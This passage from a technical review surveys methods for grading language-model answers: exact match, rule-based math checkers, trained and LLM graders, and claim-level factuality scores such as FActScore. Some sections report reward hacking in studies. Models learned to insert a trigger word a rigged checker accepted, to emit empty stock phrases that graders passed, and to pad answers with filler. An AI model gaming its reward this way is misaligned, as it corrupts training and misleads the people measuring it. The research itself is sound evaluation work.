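A birth date can be correct to the day, the month or the year, but most datasets have reference answers at only one of these levels. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) replaces the single list of reference answers with an ordered series of lists, A₁, A₂ and so on, from the most specific to the least. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England".

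A response counts as correct if its token F1 against any of these answers is above a threshold. It also gets a score for informativeness, which depends on the most specific list *i* that it matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

A response that matches nothing gets 0. The number λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ = 0.5, for example, the three answers score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Yona and colleagues built their dataset by giving a language model the original EntityQuestions answers, along with short descriptions from Wikidata, and asking it for less specific versions of the answers. This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. They checked 124 questions by hand and found that every added answer was factually correct, though some were trivial or out of order.

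Accepting less specific answers made little difference to how ordinary responses from Google's PaLM 2-L were scored, because the model usually gave a specific answer even when it was wrong. With greedy decoding, it matched the original answer on 49.5% of the questions and only a less specific one on another 5.6%. It matched neither on the remaining 44.9%.

The gain was close to 20 points when the researchers produced each answer by sampling several responses and prompting a model to state what they had in common. When asked for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958. All three were wrong, but the year was right, so combining them gives "1958". A string match correctly rejects each full date, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model has no information about when Bils was born.

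Vague answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. Some answers they accept hardly answer the question. For example, when asked to name August von Hayek's child, a model can answer "an economist" instead of "Friedrich Hayek".

Human judges who follow a reference answer can have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, for which the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Their judges marked "the East Side of town" as incorrect, although an accepted response from Bing Chat places the greasers on the East Side of Tulsa.

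### Newer models and rule-based checkers

Exact match can fail entirely with newer models. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports that none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in its human-judged sample matched a reference exactly. Every answer therefore scored 0, so the correlation between exact match and human judgment could not be calculated for this model.

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions. A model writes several responses to a question, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. The programs work by fixed rules, though many recognise equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that these programs fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

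Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems, using labels from GPT-4o that agreed closely with human judgments. Precision was above 99%, but average recall was only 86%. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%. A checker may fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which the researchers attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve.

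Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger count in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 responses that one checker had rejected and used two language models to regrade them. Both models marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with only one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so the share of all correct responses that the checker rejected could be higher or lower. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

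Checkers also differ greatly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. These percentages depend on which rewrites Xin chose, and models may produce such forms more or less often in practice.

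These errors slow training. Xu and colleagues found that, at one stage, the checker rejected all eight responses to 50% of the questions, while language-model judges rejected all eight for only 35%. The training method learns from differences between responses to the same question, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same label. Huang and colleagues had a small language model re-examine the rejected responses during training. The resulting model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when they used the rules alone.

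### Wrong answers that match

Wang and colleagues found that few wrong responses passed string matching by containing the reference answer. On Natural Questions, it wrongly accepted 1.1% of all responses, or about 4% of the incorrect ones. The problem was worst for ChatGPT-3.5, where 4% of the accepted responses were wrong.

Misleading mentions made up between 1% and 6% of the errors sorted by hand. In one example, a response to a question about who wrote *The Great Gatsby* names F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend of Ernest Hemingway. The category also includes denials, so the figures don't show how common negation, hedging or listing several answers is by itself.

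Mathematics checkers seldom accept wrong answers either, but the exceptions can be systematic. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

A rule that rarely misjudges ordinary responses may do so more often once a model trains against it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in normal training. Containment has a similar weakness, since a model could raise its score by listing many possible answers.

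### Whether rankings survive

Despite these errors, string matching may still correctly rank systems that phrase their answers alike. Data from Kamalloo and colleagues partly support this. Without the two versions of InstructGPT, exact match and the human judges order 36 of the remaining 45 pairs of systems the same way and seven the opposite way, which raises tau from 0.23 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement came from comparing long answers with short ones.

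Small differences in exact-match scores are still unreliable. EviGen scored one point higher than FiD-KD under exact match, a difference of about three answers out of 301, but six points lower under human judgment.

String matching and human judges rank the five systems tested by Wang and colleagues in the same order on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, only DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 change places, and these two differ in both answer length and matching rule. This is less change than Wang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that string matching changes the ranking significantly. The gaps between systems change more. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT-4 leads DPR + FiD by 9.9 points when humans judge the answers, but by only 2.6 points under string matching.

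*CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, provides more recent evidence in defence of string matching. When the researchers compared whole systems on the text questions, most automatic scores correlated very highly with human judgment. The researchers think this is because many of the answers are names. On questions about images, the correlations dropped substantially for every method except LLM graders.

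String matching is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems that give bare names in the same format and have well-separated scores. It is less reliable for comparing a new model with an older one, because Huang and colleagues found that checkers miss more correct answers from stronger models. A rule that wrongly rejects a fifth of every system's correct answers keeps the systems in order, but it also mislabels those answers, and a probe trains on the individual labels.

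## Grading by meaning with a reference answer

Suppose a question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most, and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers". "Secondary school" is just as good an answer, since the question already mentions teachers, but exact match rejects it. Token F1 gives it 0.8, but gives a slightly higher score to "P is not equal to NP" when the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", even though the two claims differ. No F1 cut-off can therefore accept the first answer and reject the second. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give both examples in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. They trained a classifier to compare the meanings of two answers instead of their words.

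### Classifiers trained on human judgments

Bulian and colleagues define a response as equivalent to the reference answer if, given the question, it contains all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive. This relation is asymmetric. Their raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was just "HIV/AIDS", but if the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would omit the medication.

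The raters compared answers from several reading-comprehension systems with SQuAD's reference answers, skipping exact matches. They gave 23,260 ratings and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

The researchers then trained BERT on 9,090 of these pairs to predict the human verdict. The classifier, BEM (for "BERT matching"), takes the response, the reference answer and the question as input. In one comparison, it agreed with the raters on 89.3% of pairs when the question was left out of the input and 90.7% when it was included. Adding the passage lowered agreement to 89.5%, perhaps because few pairs depend on the passage and most of its text is irrelevant.

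BEM's accuracy on the test pairs was 89.7%. Token F1 reached 76.0% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 82.9% with a cut-off tuned on the training data. Exact match rejected every pair, so its accuracy of 54.7% is the share of pairs that weren't equivalent.

BEM also carried over fairly well to NQ-Open, a harder dataset. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 answers that matched no reference exactly and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. But BEM was trained on answers that systems copied from a passage. A model that writes its own answers may add a middle name or a more precise date. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted such additions, even though they may be invented.

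### Language models as graders

To grade with an LLM, a researcher writes a prompt containing the grading rules, the question, the reference answer and the response, and the model returns a verdict. This doesn't require thousands of rated pairs, and the researcher can change the rules by editing the prompt.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions designed to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its grading prompt is widely copied. The grader, a version of ChatGPT, assigns each answer one of three verdicts. The examples below are for a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, with the reference answer "Wout Weghorst".

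| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The response doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

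Containment match would accept the second example.

The third verdict separates models that make mistakes from models that decline to answer. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. But Claude declined 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o got 38.6%.

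The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages. With *C* correct responses, *A* attempts and *N* questions, it works out as:

F = 2C / (N + A)

This gives GPT-4o 38.4% and Claude 35.0%. The formula rewards guessing, because one more attempt raises the expected F whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. For GPT-4o, that means any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind and suggest subtracting *p* points for each wrong answer instead. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), or 90% for *p* = 9.

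They did not formally study the grader's accuracy, but they read 100 responses with each verdict and disagreed with only two of the 300.

### Hedges, extra details and numbers

Google researchers revised both the questions and the grading prompt a year later. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for responses that the original prompt handled inconsistently. They had the grader mark each response ten times at a temperature of 2, which makes its output very random, and then read the responses with the most disagreement. Four kinds stood out:

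- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- numbers that were roughly right
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- hedges and partial refusals

Under the revised prompt, the grader considers only the part of the response that answers the question. If a response mentions several candidates but gives one as its final answer, the grader judges that one. If it gives no final answer, the verdict is "not attempted", so listing possible answers earns no credit. The prompt also covers differences in detail. For example, "San Francisco" is correct when the reference is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city.

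For numbers, the original prompt required a response to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference answer. The range is about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts still have to be exact. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader rejected 8,333, but the new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes it. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

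Some of the ranges are debatable. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but its accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

Other researchers have added a verdict for answers at the wrong level of detail. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) have their grader label each answer "correct", "incorrect", "partially" or "other". In early trials, the "partially" option made verdicts more stable, probably because the grader no longer had to force borderline answers into another category. They calculate accuracy without the "partially" and "other" answers, which together make up less than 5% of responses.

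### A four-step grading procedure

Gekhman and colleagues needed labels for hundreds of thousands of sampled answers, so they used a fairly small grader, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. They chose it because it was larger than the three models under test and came from a different family. A plain prompt didn't work well enough, and neither did a general instruction to reason step by step. They therefore wrote out a short decision procedure for each of their four relations. For questions about a person's spouse, the steps are:

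1. If the reference answer isn't a person, return "wrong gold" and stop.
2. If the response isn't a person, return "incorrect" and stop.
3. If both refer to the same person, return "correct" and stop.
4. Check again that both are people and that they are different people. If so, return "incorrect". Otherwise, return "error".

The example question in the prompt is who Umberto I of Italy was married to. If the reference answer is "Margherita of Savoy", the response "Queen Margherita" is accepted at step 3, "Italy" fails at step 2, and "Elena of Montenegro", his daughter-in-law, fails at step 4.

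Sometimes the grader reasoned correctly but gave the wrong letter. The researchers caught these cases with simple text checks, for example by flagging a "correct" verdict when the fourth step called the two people different. If an answer still ended in a labelling error, they dropped the whole question, because removing single answers could have distorted the set of answers they wanted to rank.

To test the grader, Gekhman and colleagues read 1,080 of its verdicts, half acceptances and half rejections, and weighted the results by how common each kind was. Precision was 100% for record labels, 96.4% for spouses, 94.0% for authors and 90.8% for manufacturers. Recall was 100% for all four, compared with 19–40% for exact match, though the researchers expect the grader's true recall to be slightly lower.

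Precision looks worse than the grader's error rate because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. For spouses, the grader wrongly accepted an estimated 130 of more than 311,000 wrong answers, or 0.04%. Those 130 still made up almost 4% of the answers it labelled "correct".

### Matching a reference and judging without one

Some researchers ask a language model to grade a response given only the question, so the grader has to know or work out the answer. With a reference answer, it only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much difference the reference answer makes. They also tested multiple choice, which avoids the grading problem by having the model being evaluated pick from a list.

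They report agreement with the true labels as *Scott's pi*, because plain percentages can mislead. If 70% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², where *m* is the average of the share of responses the grader labels "correct" and the share that are actually correct. The grader that accepts everything has *m* = 0.85 and Pₑ = 0.745, so its π is −0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

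The first test used a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based checker supplied the true labels.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
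| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, picking the option with the highest likelihood | 0.07 |

A tiny model that was given the reference answer did far better at grading than a model almost 400 times its size that wasn't. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject some correct answers, so a few of the remaining disagreements may be the checker's mistakes.

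Under ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the grading errors gave the model credit for questions it couldn't answer without the options. The options alone can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on only the options, and it picked the right one for 41% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where random guessing would get 10%.

Judging each option separately produced an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching. But a π of 0.43 at that accuracy means that roughly 28% of the individual labels were wrong. The two accuracies were still close because about as many wrong answers were labelled correct as correct answers were labelled wrong.

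MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas. To test answers in ordinary language, the researchers took MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses per dataset from four models. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When given the reference answer, recent large models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

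This second comparison somewhat favours matching, because the humans also graded by comparing each response with the reference. If a reference is wrong, a judge that accepts a correct response is marked wrong. The gap on MATH suggests that this is not the main explanation.

Model rankings also changed when models had to answer without options. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a distilled version of Llama 70B fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell, while several small proprietary models, including GPT-4o mini, rose. Swapping one matching model for another did not significantly change the rankings. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

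### Questions with many valid answers

Matching works less well when a question has many correct answers. If a model is asked to name an odd number and the reference is 7, the response 12,345 is correct but doesn't match. No list can include every odd number, but a grader can check any response by dividing it by two.

Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. A standard algorithm can check a response quickly by measuring the path. To grade by matching, a grader would need every valid network as a reference and would have to decide whether the response has the same structure as one of them, which is the graph isomorphism problem. They call this problem NP-hard, which has not been proven, but matching would be impractical here even if each comparison were easy, because there are so many valid networks.

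Direct checking is therefore the better method when a property defines the correct answers and a program can test for it, as when code is run against tests. Factual questions seldom allow this. To check whether someone founded a company, a judge must recall the fact or search for it unless a reference answer supplies it. When a factual question has several right answers, the usual remedy is to list more reference answers or narrow the question. SimpleQA told its question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" instead of "when".

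### Errors in the reference answers

A grader that follows the reference answer also repeats any mistakes in it. Wei and colleagues estimated how common these mistakes are in SimpleQA by having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read these 56 and found that 15 were actually right. Another 13 were the third person's mistakes, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month as well. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions or references, including ambiguous wording and reputable sources that disagreed. Wei and colleagues therefore put the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.

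Haas and colleagues found more bad questions. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these (12%), of which 101 were ambiguous or had conflicting answers and 44 were numerical questions whose sources differed by more than 5%. The two estimates use different standards, but the selection of questions probably also contributed to the difference. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A wrong reference answer makes every model look incorrect, so this method tends to keep bad questions.

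*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits its closed-book questions to facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, so that its reference answers don't become outdated. It also requires every answer to be supported by Wikipedia.

The "wrong gold" verdict in Gekhman and colleagues' procedure covers only references of the wrong type, such as a place instead of a person. The grader is not instructed to flag a reference that names the wrong person.

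### Graders that override the reference

A grader's stored knowledge can conflict with the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested the effect of this conflict by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For each question, they wrote one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept whichever response matches the reference in the prompt.

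The table shows the accuracy of five of the thirteen graders when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. SciQ has science questions, and PopQA has questions about people, works and places.

| Grader | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | PopQA, original | PopQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
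| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

A grader that rejected every response would score 50% with the replaced references. Llama scored 36.2%, so it also accepted more than a quarter of the responses that contradicted the reference in the prompt. Most of its errors, however, came from rejecting responses that matched that reference.

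Several results suggest that the grader's stored knowledge causes the drop. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the grader itself would have given. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, for which models tend to have weaker stored knowledge. Larger models were not reliably better. Plausible replacements did less harm than random ones, but they still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ to 77.1%.

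Random replacements are much stranger than the errors in real datasets, so these figures overstate the problem in ordinary grading. Overriding a wrong reference can even produce a more accurate label. But the labels then follow the reference for some facts and the grader's memory for others, and nobody can tell which from the verdict alone. This inconsistency also complicates one of Gekhman and colleagues' reasons for choosing a larger grader, which was that its greater factual knowledge could help.

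*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when grading. It warns that newer models may be worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader, its accuracy fell by less than three points on every dataset.

The wording of the prompt changes the size of the effect. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt and by 34.1 under a firmer instruction to follow the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, the same request reduced the drop on all four datasets. A prompt that works well on ordinary responses may therefore do badly when the reference is implausible. Including some deliberately replaced references when testing a grader is a practical way to check for this.

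### Blank and formulaic responses

Graders sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this while training a model with a grader's verdicts as the reward. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the grader kept accepting them.

The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on several graders. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, although their rates were higher for some phrases and on other datasets. Having the grader reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help.

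Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced the problem substantially, perhaps because the grader could no longer start solving the question. But some answers, such as "secondary school", are equivalent to the reference only in the context of the question, so a grader that doesn't see it may misjudge them.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Both models accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, which were not among the added examples. On ordinary responses, the smaller model's verdicts still agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Scott's pi) of 0.90.

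Ordinary answers to factual questions are rarely blank, so this weakness matters most when a model trains against the grader. A "not attempted" verdict probably also helps, since it gives the grader a suitable label for an empty response.

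## Scoring long and open-ended answers

A long response can contain the reference answer and still be mostly false, and some requests, such as "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England", have no single reference answer. Kamalloo and colleagues encountered the first problem when they read the 86 answers from InstructGPT (without examples) that their human judges had rejected. In 47 of them, they found material they could not attribute to any source. For example, InstructGPT's answer about the 1975 Oscar for best actor describes in detail a win by Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976.

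Even with the reference answer, InstructGPT as a grader accepted 30 of these 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. This helps explain why InstructGPT and BEM both ranked InstructGPT without examples above InstructGPT with 64 examples, while the human judges did the opposite.

### The share of claims that a source supports

A grader gives one verdict on the whole response. Claim-by-claim scoring instead splits the response into short claims, checks each against a source, and reports the share the source supports. Suppose a model answers the Connecticut question with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the state's largest city. It lies on the Connecticut River, Mark Twain lived there, and it dates from 1735."

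| Claim | Supported |
|---|---|
| Hartford is the capital of Connecticut | yes |
| Hartford is the largest city in Connecticut | no (Bridgeport is) |
| Hartford lies on the Connecticut River | yes |
| Mark Twain lived in Hartford | yes |
| Hartford dates from 1735 | no (it dates from the 1630s) |

Containment match finds "hartford" and gives full marks. Claim scoring gives 3/5, or 60%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this into a standard measure. For a response *y* with a list of claims A and a knowledge source C:

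f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count.

Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Freelancers corrected a draft list of claims for each biography, and other freelancers labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do.

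ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less accurate later in the biography, so a test with short answers can miss errors that appear in longer ones.

To avoid the cost of human labels, Min and colleagues had a program retrieve Wikipedia passages for each claim and ask a language model whether the claim was true. They report an error below two points, but that is the error in a system's average score when the best checker is chosen for each system. The checker that was 0.4 points off when scoring ChatGPT was 9.9 points off when scoring PerplexityAI. Using ChatGPT as the checker gave more accurate verdicts on single claims but often less accurate averages, because most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, so they didn't cancel out. A researcher who wants labels for training a probe needs accurate verdicts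 on single claims, even if the average is further off.

### Checking claims on any topic

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. Its prompt set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including chemistry and historical events, according to *IUQ* (2026). Its checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims irrelevant to the prompt, and looks up the rest with Google Search.

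*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdworkers 72% of the time and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. The agreement rate therefore probably understates SAFE's accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found human annotators less reliable on long factual responses than AI annotators with checking tools, and cites evidence that assertive wording can distort how many errors people notice.

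*VERISCORE* (2024) skips statements that nobody can verify, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". It reads the surrounding sentences when it extracts a claim, so it doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step. It is still slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that VERISCORE takes about 60 model or search calls and 100 seconds to score an average response, which has 14 sentences and produces 23 claims. *VeriFastScore* instead uses a single model to extract and check claims together.

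In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run the whole process. It groups claims about the same entity, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the results for the rest of the group. They compared it with earlier checkers on human-annotated responses. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and the false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts.

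| Checker | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | False support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer (Qwen3 8B) | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

Even the best checker here accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. A strong model without search gets a higher macro-F1 than the four older pipelines, so searching more doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The comparison is limited because Zheng and colleagues score only the claims they can match to the human annotators' claims by string similarity. FActScore's claims often had no match, so its figures cover a small part of the text.

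*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for VeriScore. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and among these VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. That implies a false support rate of a few percent, not 50%. The two studies used different responses, and claims on which two people agree are probably easier to judge. A checker's error rate on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on another.

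### Splitting and context

The score also depends on how finely a program splits the text. In the Hartford example, dividing the third claim into "Hartford lies on a river" and "The river is the Connecticut River" would raise the score from 3/5 to 4/6. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies by the model Alpaca 7B and got scores from 27.4% to 37.5%. The claims can also vary between runs of a single method. Amatya and colleagues ran the same extraction twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of the responses.

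A claim can also lose its meaning when it is taken out of its sentence. "He won it in 1976" can't be checked without knowing who won what. Good splitters mostly avoid this problem. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reviewed 410 extracted claims and found that one misrepresented the response and 13 needed more context.

Checking claims separately can miss errors when two people share a name, because a biography that mixes their lives is false even if each claim is true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) groups the claims that seem to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's information. On such mixed biographies, this gives scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore.

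Two approaches from August 2026 split answers less finely. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the basic fact they modify. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps simple sentences whole. It links the entities that a sentence connects, and if they all form one compact network, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks the links one by one, rebuilds the doubtful ones into fuller claims, and searches again. This method had the best average results across five underlying models on the paper's own sentence-level test.

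### Omissions and padding

Min and colleagues give an example of a biography of Mary I that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. FActScore doesn't penalise the gap. A common remedy is to add a recall term. With *S* supported claims out of *T*, and *K* as the number of supported claims that a good response should have:

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

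F1@K combines P and R in the same way as token F1.

With *K* = 20, a response with ten claims, all supported, gets P = 1, R = 0.5 and an F1@20 of 0.67. A response with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, scores higher, at 0.8, although a third of its claims lack support.

The recall term greatly lowers the scores of very short responses. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained wrote biographies of about three words. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 37.4%, but an F1@20 of about 4%.

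*K* is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often set it to a median over the models they are testing, so adding a model to the comparison can change every other model's score. In Amatya and colleagues' data, raising *K* from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331.

This kind of recall also counts claims regardless of their importance. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore supplies reference facts for 1,096 prompts, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and takes their importance into account. Both again rely on a reference answer, now in the form of a list of facts, which can be incomplete, as it can for list questions.

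The opposite problem is padding, which raises a response's score without correcting its errors. Adding five obvious truths to the Hartford response, such as "Connecticut is in the United States", raises its score from 60% to 80%. *Core* (2024) tuned models to produce uninformative or repetitive text and found that both kinds scored higher on several claim-based measures. It adds a filter that removes this advantage.

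Models can learn to pad their answers when claim scores are used as a training reward. Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained this way for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. The answer received 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factual part of the reward.

Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied prompts, for all models that wrote long responses. The true effect may be smaller because, where the two human annotators agreed, only 55% of the claims that the relevance filter removed were irrelevant.

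### Silent and mistaken sources

FActScore and VeriScore count a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model, counts these cases separately. As the articles moved further from the starting subject, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. Most of the drop came from claims that the auditors couldn't confirm or refute from their sources.

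For the most remote articles, the score is 56% if unsettled claims count as incorrect and over 96% if they are excluded. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the audit can't establish that because any number of the unsettled claims could be false.

Changing the source has a similar effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported.

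Sources can also be wrong or contradict themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose table credited the producer Sajid Nadiadwala with one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, while its text said he won several for it.

### Labelling false names and dates

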